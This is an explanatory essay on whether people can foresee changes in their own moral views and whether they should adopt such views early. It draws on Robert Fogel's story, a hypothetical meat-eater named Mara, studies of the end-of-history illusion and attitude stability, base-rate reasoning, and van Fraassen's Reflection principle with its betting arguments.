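# Predicting and endorsing changes in your own moral views

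## What it means to predict a change in your own moral views

People's moral views change over a lifetime, and sometimes a person can predict a change in her own. She can then adopt the later view at once, wait for it, or try to prevent the change. Deciding which to do involves the theory of rational belief, decision theory, and metaethics, which studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, could make them correct.

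The economic historian Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel Prize, faced this choice when he graduated from Cornell University in 1948. His father offered him a job in the family's profitable meat business, and American Youth for Democracy, the youth wing of the Communist Party, offered him one as an activist, which *The Great Quantifier* in Cornell Alumni Magazine describes as unpaid. His father argued that if Fogel really believed in the cause, he should take the better wage and hire several activists with the extra money. Fogel thought this made some sense, according to a recollection quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *Future Self Paternalism*. But he expected that he would give away all the extra money in the first year, less each year after that, and eventually nothing. "I feared I would be co-opted," he said, and he turned his father down.

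His commitment to the Party ended anyway, in 1956. According to the magazine, Marxist forecasts of mass unemployment kept failing, and Fogel began to doubt whether Marxists understood capitalism at all. His long-time co-author Stanley Engerman, in the American Historical Association's *Robert Fogel* (2013), instead cites Khrushchev's speech on Stalin and the Soviet invasion of Hungary. On either account, events changed Fogel's mind, not the comfortable salary he had guarded against. It is less clear how much his values changed. In an interview, the Nobel Prize's *Robert W. Fogel* (2004), he remarked that his sons now thought him too liberal and that he hadn't changed his position very much. He also said that rich countries should give something like 1% of their national product to poor ones. Perhaps he gave up a theory of how economies work but kept much of the concern that had drawn him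 to it. A passing remark made half a century later is weak evidence for that, but the possibility shows that a forecast like "my politics will change" doesn't specify whether your values will change or only your beliefs about how economies work.

Mara, a hypothetical person, eats meat and sees nothing wrong with it. Her closest friends have stopped, and she has read a few of the arguments, which she enjoys less as arguments than she used to. She expects that within five years she will think eating meat is wrong. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, whom Hanson quotes in *Info Has No Trend*, was in roughly this position. He listed animal rights among the causes likely to gain ground and asked whether he should revise his own views now. He was least sure of his view on animal rights, because he likes to eat meat and suspected that this had shaped his opinion.

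### Three questions about one forecast

Mara faces three questions: whether she can predict the change, whether she should hold the later view now, and whether she should welcome the change or resist it. People easily confuse these in conversation ("you know you'll come round, so why not admit it?"), but each depends on different considerations.

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it. Either way, you expect to lose. But you base the prediction on evidence anyone else could use, such as how good your opponent is, and the decision on whatever you think counts in favour of losing. Hieronymi's subject is decisions about what to do, but something similar holds for moral judgements. The evidence that Mara will condemn meat-eating consists of facts about Mara: her friends, her reading, her growing unease, and what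 became of people like her. Whether meat-eating is wrong depends, on most views, on facts about animals and on what people owe them. A brother who thinks the case against meat is nonsense could therefore still agree with her forecast.

The prediction must also include the direction of the change. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) writes that moral change is certain, and that vegetarianism is perhaps one of the minority causes that will become universal, but that nobody can know which attitudes will change and how. If that is all Mara knows, she has no forecast to act on. But she claims to expect a foreseeable shift, meaning a change in her moral views whose direction she can predict.

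Even if Mara is right about the direction in which her view will change, it is unclear what she should think today. Hieronymi describes someone who trusts a friend's confident forecast that she will decide to adopt a child, although she does not yet see the reasons in the way the friend expects her to. Mara could likewise be sure that the argument about meat will persuade her, but not yet be persuaded. The Reflection principle conflicts with this position because it requires her present confidence to match the average of the confidence she expects to have later. The essay *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* similarly recommends adopting a foreseen conclusion immediately. That advice concerns conclusions a person would reach by her own reasoning, so before following it, Mara needs to know whether reasoning is what will change her mind.

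Mara can choose between welcoming and resisting the change only if she can influence whether it happens. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to a person's efforts, which people often confuse. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of turning fatal whatever the patient does, the outcome is uncertain but impervious, and the patient can only plan around it. Mara's change of view might be close to certain and still depend on her choices, such as whom she eats with.

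Fogel thought he could avoid the change he predicted, and he did so by refusing a job. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, offers some support for this caution by arguing that imperfect people have responsibilities to manage themselves, which seem to require taking account of the predictable ways they are liable to go wrong. Hanson doubts that people in Fogel's position are entitled to assume that the change would be a mistake, since their later selves should be just as rational and better informed. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Hanson also criticised for wanting to commit his future selves to charitable giving, replied that he was mostly hedging against a change of preference. His later self might know everything he knew and simply care less. Hanson's challenge is much stronger against someone who expects to learn something than against someone who expects to stop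 caring, but people can predict that their views will change without knowing which of these will happen.

### Views, values and endorsement

A *moral view* is a judgement that something is right, wrong, good or bad. Holding a view is different from acting on it or saying it aloud. A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake, together with how much weight she gives it. Fogel worried about changes in both, because he thought his father's offer might change his views or at least weaken his commitment. For example, a man can go on believing that capitalism is unjust while giving less and less of his salary to the cause.

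A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Mara might have a credence of 0.2 that eating meat is wrong, but a credence of 0.8 that she will think it wrong in five years. The Reflection principle addresses how closely these two credences should be tied.

*Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by her credence that the act would lead to it, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. This works well enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it is incomplete when the utilities themselves will change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) illustrates this with Aneri, who must choose between training for the police and a job in conservation. She currently values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and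 by those values conservation suits her better. But jobs socialise people, and in the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. The formula doesn't specify whether she should use her present utilities or her later ones; Fogel, who had much the same problem, used his present ones.

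*Reflective endorsement* is approval of a view, or of the way one would come to hold it, after careful thought. A person can endorse a change in their values before it happens. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and considers joking a waste of time, yet he would like to value frivolity somewhat more than he does. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would gradually bring this about. Mara, by contrast, might foresee that she will condemn meat-eating and dread the change, picturing herself as a tiresome guest at family dinners. Or she might endorse the view but not the way she would come to hold it, if she would be glad to become a vegetarian but objects to being nagged into it.

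### What exactly would change

When Mara says "I'll think differently about meat", at least six different things could be on their way.

Mara's *factual beliefs* could change. She might learn that pigs suffer more on farms than she had thought. Nora Ammann's *1. Premise one* (2023), from a series of essays on value change, gives the example of a person who wants a yellow box because they think it contains chocolates. When they learn that the box is empty, they stop wanting it, but they like chocolate as much as before. Similarly, Mara may have cared about suffering all along and only now discovered that her dinner involves a lot of it.

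Her *moral beliefs* could change, so that she now judges an act wrong that she used to judge permissible. This can happen without any change in her values. If she already thinks needless suffering is wrong, learning one new fact about farms may be enough to change her moral view about eating bacon. Her moral beliefs could also change because she has started to care about animals for their own sake, in which case her values have changed too.

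A change in *motivation* can happen without a change in moral view. Mara might have believed for years that eating meat is wrong without feeling moved to act on it, and then begun to feel motivated. Ord feared the reverse, that he would keep his moral beliefs but lose the motivation to act on them.

The other possible changes are less closely related to the moral question. Her *abilities* could change if she learned to cook without meat. Her *incentives* could change if meat became expensive or her friends began to admire people who avoid it. Her *public statements* could also change. She might tell people at dinner that meat is murder because they expect her to, then buy a burger on the way home.

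*Value change* is a change in what a person cares about or how much she cares about it. New facts, skills, incentives or public statements don't count by themselves. In practice, the distinction is less clear. A film shot inside a slaughterhouse might teach Mara how the place works, and it might also make her care about chickens in a way that no list of facts would have. Even if we knew that the film had changed her, we still wouldn't know whether it had changed her beliefs, her values or both.

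Ammann divides value change into three kinds. In *value replacement*, a new value replaces an old one on the same issue, as when Anna, a meat-eater, changes her values about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In *value development*, a person adds a value and keeps the ones she had, as when Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion too. In *value refinement*, a person develops a more detailed version of a value she already holds. Clara, for example, once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann does not insist that the three kinds exclude one another or cover every case.

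Mara's forecast fits three kinds of change. She might replace her old view of animals altogether, or add a concern for them to what she already cares about. She might also notice that her dislike of cruelty covers dogs and horses but, for no good reason, not pigs. The kind of change probably matters for whether she can endorse it. If she extends her dislike of cruelty to pigs, she can defend the result today with something she already believes. If she replaces her old view, she has less basis for defending the new one, because she would have to judge it by the value it replaces.

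Ammann also proposes two conditions for genuine value change. The change must be substantial enough to show in a person's reasoning and behaviour, and it must have been possible, in the relevant sense, for the change to go another way. Otherwise the person may only be developing a value they already had. A change that Mara confidently predicts can still meet the second condition, because it can be likely without being inevitable. Ammann excludes what she calls "pretend" change, such as when someone acts against their values at gunpoint.

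### Why behaviour does not reveal the change

Coercion at gunpoint is easy to spot, but ordinary cases are much harder, and a toy model helps to show why. Suppose Mara gives up meat when her moral concern for animals plus the social reward for abstaining is greater than the personal burden of abstaining. Concern here means the weight she gives to animals with her factual beliefs held fixed, so a rise in concern is by definition a change in her values. In arbitrary units, her concern is currently 6, the reward is 0 and the burden is 10, so she eats meat.

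| Situation | Concern | Reward | Concern + reward | Cost | Eats meat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| She learns to cook without meat | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Her friends approve of abstaining | 6 | 5 | 11 | 10 | No |
| She comes to care more about animals | 11 | 0 | 11 | 10 | No |

Someone who watched only what Mara ate would see in each of the last three rows that she used to eat meat and now doesn't, but her values have changed only in the last. If she moved to a city where nobody cared what she ate, the Mara who had stopped for her friends would start eating meat again, since 6 is less than 10, and the other two would not. Her values could also change without changing what she eats. If her concern rose from 6 to 9 and nothing else changed, her values would have changed a lot, but she would still be eating meat.

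One way to avoid the difficulty is to deny that there is anything behind the behaviour to find. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states. On that definition, the last three rows describe the same change in preference. Most economists did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), and Mara has her own reason not to. She wants to know whether she will come to think something is wrong, and she can't learn that from a record of her lunches.

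In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and look for changes in prices or incomes whenever behaviour shifts. Their best-known example answers the earlier economist Alfred Marshall, who observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker suggest that the listener values the appreciation of music, which he produces using time and skill. Past listening adds to his skill, so each hour yields more appreciation. This lowers the effective price of appreciation, and he consumes more of it, even though he values it exactly as much as he did at the beginning. Mara's second row works the same way, with cooking in place of listening.

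That is a good reason to look for a simpler explanation before concluding that someone's values have changed, but it does not show that the simpler explanation is always true. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they defend it as useful. An economist could redescribe even the last row by supposing that Mara always wanted a clear conscience and now had to give up more meat to have one. Since such a redescription is nearly always available, behaviour alone can't prove that values have changed, or that they haven't. This may not matter much for predicting meat sales, but it matters a good deal for Mara. If the cooking explanation is right, she will stop eating meat without ever coming to think it wrong, and her forecast was false.

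A serious limit of the model is that it treats concern, reward and cost as independent, when in a real person they affect one another. Aneri's job, for example, rewards conformity and can leave her valuing it. Mara might stop eating meat to please her friends and, after two years of their company and conversation, find that she minds about the animals. Her concern has risen to 11, and she would now keep avoiding meat even if the friends left. Skill can have a similar effect, though less obviously. Ord remarks that people are biased towards moral claims that help them out and don't hinder them. While the cost to Mara of giving up meat is 10, she has a motive not to look closely at the arguments. Once she can cook and the cost is 4, that motive is weaker, and she may look. So a change that begins as pressure or skill can end as a change in value, but the table shows only where she stands at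 one moment and leaves out how she got there.

The model also doesn't make 11 a better number than 6. Whether the later Mara would be right, or just different, depends on what a moral view could be right about. Realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, so she could come to see something she had been missing. On idealising accounts, the correct view is the one she would hold if she were better informed and had thought more carefully. Expressivists take moral judgements to express attitudes such as disapproval, so when Mara calls her later view an improvement, she is taking a moral stand based on the standards she has at the time.

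## How well people foresee changes in their moral views

Mara gives herself an 80% chance of coming to condemn meat-eating within five years. To check a forecast like this, researchers could find several hundred people who had made similar ones and count how many came true. Researchers have asked people how much they expect their values to change, and they have asked the same people the same moral questions years apart, but no study appears to have recorded people's forecasts of their own moral judgements and later checked them.

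Existing studies seem to conflict on whether to believe people who predict that their moral views will change, in large part because researchers differ on what counts as a change. Psychologists have found that people expect too little change in themselves, which may be a reason to believe such a prediction. Sociologists who interview the same adults repeatedly have found that few of them change their opinions permanently, which makes the prediction less likely to be right.

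### The end of history illusion

The psychologists' claim comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Most were recruited through the website of a popular television show, and about four in five were women. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated how important ten basic values, such as hedonism, success and security, were to them. Some, chosen at random, then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest answered as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared the change that people of one age predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. For example, they compared what 30-year-olds expected of their thirties with what 40-year-olds recalled of theirs. They did not follow anyone over time.

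People predicting how much their values would change expected much less change than others remembered. The two amounts should roughly match if people both predict and remember well. The regression coefficient for being a predictor was −0.46, where 0 would mean no gap, compared with −0.14 in a similar study of personality. The gap in values narrowed with age but remained among people aged 50 and over (−0.34). Quoidbach and colleagues called the tendency to underestimate future change the "end of history illusion", because people seem to think they have now finally become who they are.

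The gap between the change people remember and the change they predict could come from faulty memory. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 30, 30-year-olds may be predicting accurately. To check this, the researchers used data from 3,808 adults whose personalities another survey had measured twice, about ten years apart. They compared correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and are lower when there is more change. The correlation was 0.52 for the actual change in that survey, 0.51 for the change their own participants remembered, and 0.65 for the change their participants predicted. This suggests that people remembered past change fairly accurately but predicted too little future change. However, the two surveys used different personality questionnaires, and none of these figures concerns values. *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett,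 2013) points out that the study of values did not address the memory problem. The researchers did find that people reported more past change than they predicted for the future when they asked 7,130 people about things that are harder to misremember, such as the name of their best friend ten years ago.

Another objection is that predicting no change can be sensible even for someone who expects to change. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 and thinks she is equally likely to be at 3 or 7 in ten years. If she gives the average, 5, the researchers will score her as predicting no change, although she is sure she will move by two points. The science writer David Berreby reported a similar point from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg: a person can consistently expect to change a lot while answering "no" to each particular change she is asked about. Quoidbach and colleagues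 had partly addressed this objection by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and they still found a gap between reported past change and predicted future change. The objection still limits what the illusion can tell us about a foreseeable shift, because someone who forecasts one has already said which way she will go.

Later studies that followed individuals are more useful, though none of them concerns moral judgements. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey of 2,390 American adults, who rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions about nine years apart. Each time, they also predicted their rating ten years ahead. 37.7% predicted the right amount of change, 26.4% predicted too much and 35.9% too little, so Harris and Busseri concluded that most people had not underestimated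 change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and concluded the opposite. They objected that Harris and Busseri had relied on averages, which can hide individual changes when rises and falls cancel out. When they compared each person's predicted and actual change, people had changed more than they expected, although the difference was small (a regression coefficient of 0.15). The papers' figures conflict less than their titles, since more people predicted too little change than too much, but nearly two thirds did not predict too little.

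*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) is probably the closest thing to a test of Mara's kind of forecast. The researchers followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. At the start, the students rated their personality and ten values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their original ratings. Averaged over all the measures, predicted change fell short of actual change by 0.72 standard deviations, a large gap. Remembered change also fell short, by 0.51, whereas the memory objection requires people to remember more change than actually occurred.

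The students were also worse at predicting decreases than increases. In the first study, those whose personality ratings fell over the year, by an average of about 12 points out of 100, had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those whose ratings rose by about 13 had predicted a rise of nearly 8. The pattern was similar for values, where a fall meant that a student had come to rate some values as less important. If moral concern works the same way, people will be worse at predicting that they will care less about something than that they will care more, which would make the fading commitment that Fogel and Ord worried about especially easy to overlook.

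Random variation in people's ratings could explain part of the headline result. When someone rates a value on two occasions, the ratings will usually differ a little even if she hasn't changed, and this difference counts towards "actual" change. Her prediction contains less of this variation because she makes it in the same sitting as her first rating. So predictions could fall short of measured change even if people foresaw all their real changes. Data from Molouki and colleagues offer a hint of this. They used two personality questionnaires, a short one on which people's answers two weeks apart correlated at about 0.80 and a longer one on which they correlated at 0.92. The longer questionnaire was the only measure that did not show the general pattern. One exception doesn't prove much, but it means that some of the change people fail to predict may never have happened.

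The size of the illusion may also depend on culture. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura examined data on around 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and American people and, according to The Psychologist, found that the two groups differed in how susceptible they were to it.

### Noise, temporary movement and durable change

Suppose a man tells an interviewer that legal abortion should not be available after rape, and two years later he says it should. He may have misheard the question, which would be noise. He may have watched a documentary that week and gone back to his old view by the spring, which would be temporary movement. Or he may have changed his mind for good.

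Researchers cannot tell from two interviews whether a changed answer reflects durable change, temporary change or noise, but a third interview helps. People who have durably changed their minds should repeat their second answer. In a large group of people whose answers changed but whose underlying views did not, about half should repeat their second answer, because some gave their untypical answer at the first interview and others at the second. If more than half repeat it, that suggests durable change. Researchers still cannot distinguish temporary change from noise, since both disappear by the third interview.

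Researchers can estimate roughly how much of the change in people's moral answers is short-lived by asking the same questions again before many people could have really changed their minds. Rehren (2020) did this in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, in a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Participants read six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to prevent five, for example by diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On the average dilemma, 49% of the 288 participants changed their rating, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Rehren had expected answers to these hard cases to be less stable than answers to ordinary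 moral questions, but answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as unstable.

The third round of the study, another week later, gives little support to the idea that these people had thought about the dilemmas and changed their minds for good reasons. The odds of switching sides in the third round were about five times as high for people who had switched between the first two rounds as for people who had not. Fewer than one in five switches came from participants who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind. So if Mara becomes convinced one day that eating meat is wrong, she should probably wait a few weeks to see whether the view lasts before counting her forecast as fulfilled.

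### What happens over years

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewed three groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014, with about two years between interviews. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 of its questions to compare two pictures of how adults form opinions. In the settled dispositions model, a person has a fixed tendency to answer a question in a certain way and departs from it only temporarily. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the last one, so a change persists until something else changes it. They predicted the third answer, y₃, from the first two:

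E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here E(y₃) is the expected third answer, α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the prediction that rests on the second answer. If people only fluctuate around a fixed position, φ is 0.5 because both earlier answers are equally informative. φ rises towards 1 if changes last, because the second answer then predicts the third better than the first does.

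Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change, including many about abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. The question about abortion after rape showed more change than most. Of 2,259 people, 257 (11%) switched their answer to it between the first and second interviews, which were two years apart. (In Rehren's study 14% switched in a week, though on harder questions.) If none of the switches were durable, about 129 of the 257 people should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did.

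Kiley and Vaisey took the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low. If everyone whose view had changed lastingly repeated the new answer and everyone else split evenly, 37 people made a lasting change, because 37 plus half of the remaining 220 makes the 147 who repeated their new answer. This is still only 1.6% of the sample. Using their own method, Kiley and Vaisey estimated that less than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% on any question. Doubling those figures gives less than 2% for most questions and at most 10% for any.

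All six questions about gay rights did show lasting change, in years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Lasting change was also more common for things that other people or physical objects help to keep in place, such as going to church, belonging to a party or owning a gun. Younger adults changed more on some questions, and the evidence of lasting change in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after age 30. But a few moral questions, including whether premarital sex is wrong, showed some lasting change without any obvious public cause.

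If everyone in the country moved in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the movement and φ would not register it. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this weakness, which matters particularly for moral forecasts. They also note that measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5, so they may have missed some real change. A second analysis, Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), treated the three groups separately and fitted models to all the answers instead of only predicting the last one. The settled dispositions model did better in 71% of 536 cases and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. They stress that a settled view is not necessarily unchangeable, and that circumstances occasionally produce lasting change.

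*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 questions from surveys in five countries, some of which had followed people for as long as 36 years. It argued that adults do change, and found that for 297 of the questions, the best-fitting model was one in which each person gradually drifts in some direction. The drift was slow, however, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues). For a view that is normally distributed in the population, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The average could conceal a few people who changed a great deal.

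Edelmann and colleagues reasoned that some adults will always change their views given enough time, so they asked how much of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting change. Across 609 questions from seven surveys, stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70% of the variation, and errors and fluctuations for 22 to 37%. Lasting change within people accounted for only 3 to 8%, and for almost none on questions about abortion and civil liberties. Their model assumes that each person moves steadily in one direction, so if someone changed her mind at 30 and changed it back at 45, they would have counted most of that as fluctuation.

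This partly reconciles the sociologists with the psychologists. People's answers change more than they expect, but much of the change doesn't last. Someone who predicts that she will hold roughly the same moral views in ten years may be right, even if she is bad at guessing her next set of questionnaire answers.

### Growing more conservative with age

Many people expect to become more conservative as they get older. Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing (2020) tested this belief in *Do People Really Become More Conservative as They Age?*, using a study that followed American high-school seniors for decades from 1965. Political attitudes were remarkably stable, but when people did change, liberals were more likely to become conservatives than conservatives were to become liberals. The popular belief is therefore right about the usual direction of change but greatly exaggerates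 how often it happens. A young liberal who expects to be a conservative at 60 is probably wrong.

Age may predict a change in values better than it predicts a change of political side. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reports research finding that personal values shift in predictable ways as people get older. But a predictable pattern across a population can consist of small individual shifts, which need not change anyone's judgement of a particular act. Differences between generations are also easy to mistake for effects of ageing. If today's 70-year-olds are stricter about sex than today's 20-year-olds, they may have been just as strict at 20.

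Education seems to matter too. Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without degrees and found that, on more than 80% of questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the variation among graduates. They warn that college itself may not be the cause, because graduates differ from other people in age, class and much else. Still, a graduate in her forties who foresees a change in her political outlook should probably doubt it more than a 20-year-old without a degree should.

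### Knowing one's own view, and other people's

To predict how their moral views will change, people must first know what those views are now, and they are less reliable about this than one might think. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey of moral statements to rate. They then used a conjuring trick with the survey sheet to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place, and asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of the view they had expressed a few minutes earlier. Researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

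The people in this experiment may still have had moral views. Some probably trusted what they took to be their own handwriting, and some may not have cared much about the statements. But the experiment shows that people can argue fluently for positions they have just rejected, so if Mara can make the vegetarian's case fluently, that is weak evidence that she is coming to believe it. She also can't assume that she will remember accurately what she used to think. A dated note of her present view and her confidence in it would be a better record than her memory.

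In *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton found that people expect others to come round to their own views over time. This bias appeared in several cultures, and for politics, scientific beliefs and tastes in entertainment. It was larger than the tendency to overestimate how many people already agree with us, and strongest when people thought their view was objectively correct. It also affected how people bet on the future popularity of politicians and, in a field experiment with 660,542 people, political donations.

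These predictions were about other people, so they don't directly show how well Mara can predict herself, but they do bear on how much she should trust friends who assure her that she will come round to their view. Her vegetarian friends would tend to expect this whether or not she showed any sign of it, and her meat-eating brother would tend to expect her to stay as she is. People who predict the moral opinions of future generations may likewise expect the opinions they already hold to win. Mara's forecast is less open to this suspicion because it goes against her current view. But Molouki and colleagues suggest that aspirations may influence people's predictions about themselves, so if Mara already half wishes she were a vegetarian, she may be reporting a hope.

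### Choosing a base rate

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a relevant group, before considering what is special about one person. The American surveys suggest that under 2% of adults durably change their view on an established moral question in two years, or about 5% in five years if the rate stays constant. The highest rate for any question, 10% in two years on the doubled count, comes to about 23% in five. These estimates are rough, because the surveys mix moral, political and practical questions, and the question with the most lasting change was about confidence in the executive branch, which had come under a new president.

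Mara differs from a randomly chosen adult because her friends have given up meat and she finds the arguments harder to dismiss. We can adjust for this by comparing how common her situation is among people who go on to change their view with how common it is among people who don't. A starting probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If her situation is ten times as common among those who change, the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. For the probability to reach 80%, her situation would have to be 76 times as common among those who change. If she starts from 23%, it would only have to be about 13 times as common.

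Hardly anyone could estimate that ratio reliably, but even a rough attempt guards against the common mistake of considering only people who changed their minds. Vegetarians often describe how they first felt uneasy about eating meat and later gave it up. Mara will hear about fewer of the people who felt uneasy for a while and then stopped thinking about it, because they have no story to tell. She would do better to think of everyone she knows who was once in her position, including those who still eat meat, and ask what share of them changed.

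She should choose a higher base rate if she is young or if public opinion on the issue is shifting a lot, as it was on gay rights during the American surveys. She should choose a lower one if her view has been steady for a long time. It would also help to ask herself the same question on several ordinary days, at least a week apart, without looking at her earlier answers. If her credence that eating meat is wrong jumps between 0.1 and 0.5, her latest answer is a poor guide to what she will believe in five years. A slow rise over a year or two would be better evidence, although it could still stop well short of the view she expects to hold.

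## The argument for adopting a foreseen moral view now

Suppose Mara has allowed for the base rates and still thinks it fairly likely that she will come to condemn meat-eating. She might conclude that she should condemn it now. In five years she will presumably know more and have thought for longer. If she already knows what a better-informed person would conclude, she seems to gain nothing by waiting.

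### The Reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this thought into a rule, the Reflection principle, in 1984. The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument a year earlier, as van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, acknowledges. The rule requires a person's present credence in a claim to equal the average of the credences she might have later, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is. In symbols:

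P₀(A) = Σ r × P₀(P₁(A) = r)

Here A is the claim, P₀ is her credence now, P₁ is her credence at some later time, and r stands for each value that her later credence might take. If she thinks she is equally likely to have a credence of 0.9 or 0.3 next year, she should have a credence of 0.6 now, because half of 0.9 plus half of 0.3 is 0.6. The 1984 version concerns one possible later credence at a time:

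P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

The vertical bar means "supposing that". Her credence in A, supposing that she will later have a credence of 0.9 in A, should be 0.9. The averaging version follows from this one if she is sure that she will have some definite credence in A.

A person can obey the principle and still expect to change her mind. The woman at 0.6 is certain that she will move by 0.3, but she doesn't know which way. A person can even think one direction much more likely than the other. Someone with a credence of 0.2 might be 80% sure that it will rise to 0.24 and 20% sure that it will fall to 0.04, since the average is still 0.2. The principle forbids only an expected shift, meaning one that remains after averaging over everything she might come to think.

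Mara's forecast violates the principle. Her credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.2, but she initially gave herself an 80% chance of thinking it wrong in five years. Let "thinking it wrong" mean having a credence of 0.9. Even if her credence would otherwise fall to zero, her expected future credence is 0.72. On the more modest forecast of 34% from the base rates, it is still at least 0.31. To satisfy the principle with her present credence of 0.2, she could give herself at most a 22% chance of reaching 0.9. So if the principle is right, she has to revise either her forecast or her view of eating meat.

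### Losing money to your later self

Van Fraassen originally defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose a man's credence in some claim is 0.4, and he is sure it will be 0.7 next month. A ticket pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If he sets prices by his credences, he thinks 40 cents is a fair price for the ticket today and will think 70 cents is fair next month. A bookmaker buys the ticket from him for 40 cents now and sells it back to him for 70 cents next month. He then neither owes nor is owed anything on the ticket, so he has lost 30 cents whether or not the claim is true, and he could have worked this out before he sold it.

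If the man is unsure what he will come to think, the bookmaker needs one more bet. Suppose the man's credence is 0.4, but he thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 next month, so the principle requires it to be 0.6 now. He sells the ticket for 40 cents and buys it back for 90 or 30, so he loses 50 cents or gains 10. The bookmaker also offers him an even bet on his future credence. The man wins 30 cents if it rises to 0.9 and loses 30 cents if it falls to 0.3, which he considers fair because he thinks the two are equally likely. With both bets, he loses 20 cents whichever way his credence moves.

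According to Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, the philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher replied that a sensible person would see this coming and refuse the first trade. A defender of the argument can answer that the bets were only meant to show what is wrong with the man's opinions. If he has to keep turning down trades he considers fair, something probably is wrong with his opinions.

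Moral claims raise a different difficulty, because nothing settles the bet. No official will ever announce whether eating meat is wrong, so Mara has no reason to pay 20 cents, or anything at all, for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. The man lost his 30 cents in the buying and selling, since the payouts cancelled, but he agreed to those prices only because he thought the ticket might pay. If he had expected it never to pay, it would have been worth nothing to him in either month, whatever his credences, and the bookmaker couldn't have made any money.

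Van Fraassen gives a version that uses trades of toys, so it needs no payout that depends on a fact about the world. A boy called Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He would trade three marbles for one block now and give nine blocks to get the marbles back next year, which would leave him with eight fewer blocks. A trader could in principle exploit a change in Mara's concern for animals in the same way.

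However, this version would condemn ordinary changes of taste. Pettigrew describes Erik, who loves white-knuckle rides and expects not to enjoy them at 90. If Erik paid a lot for a ride ticket at 30 and sold it cheaply at 90, he would lose money, but that is no reason for him to stop enjoying rides at 30. He should just be careful about what he buys and sells, and when. If Mara's change of view would be like Erik's change of taste, a trader's ability to profit from it gives her no reason to bring it forward.

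By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest his case on betting arguments of this kind. He suspected that they depend on too simple a theory of decision, though he still thought they were useful for illustrating the issues. Philosophers still discuss such arguments. In *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), van Fraassen comments on work by Michael Rescorla, who examines how the principle relates to betting arguments that use a weaker notion of sure loss.

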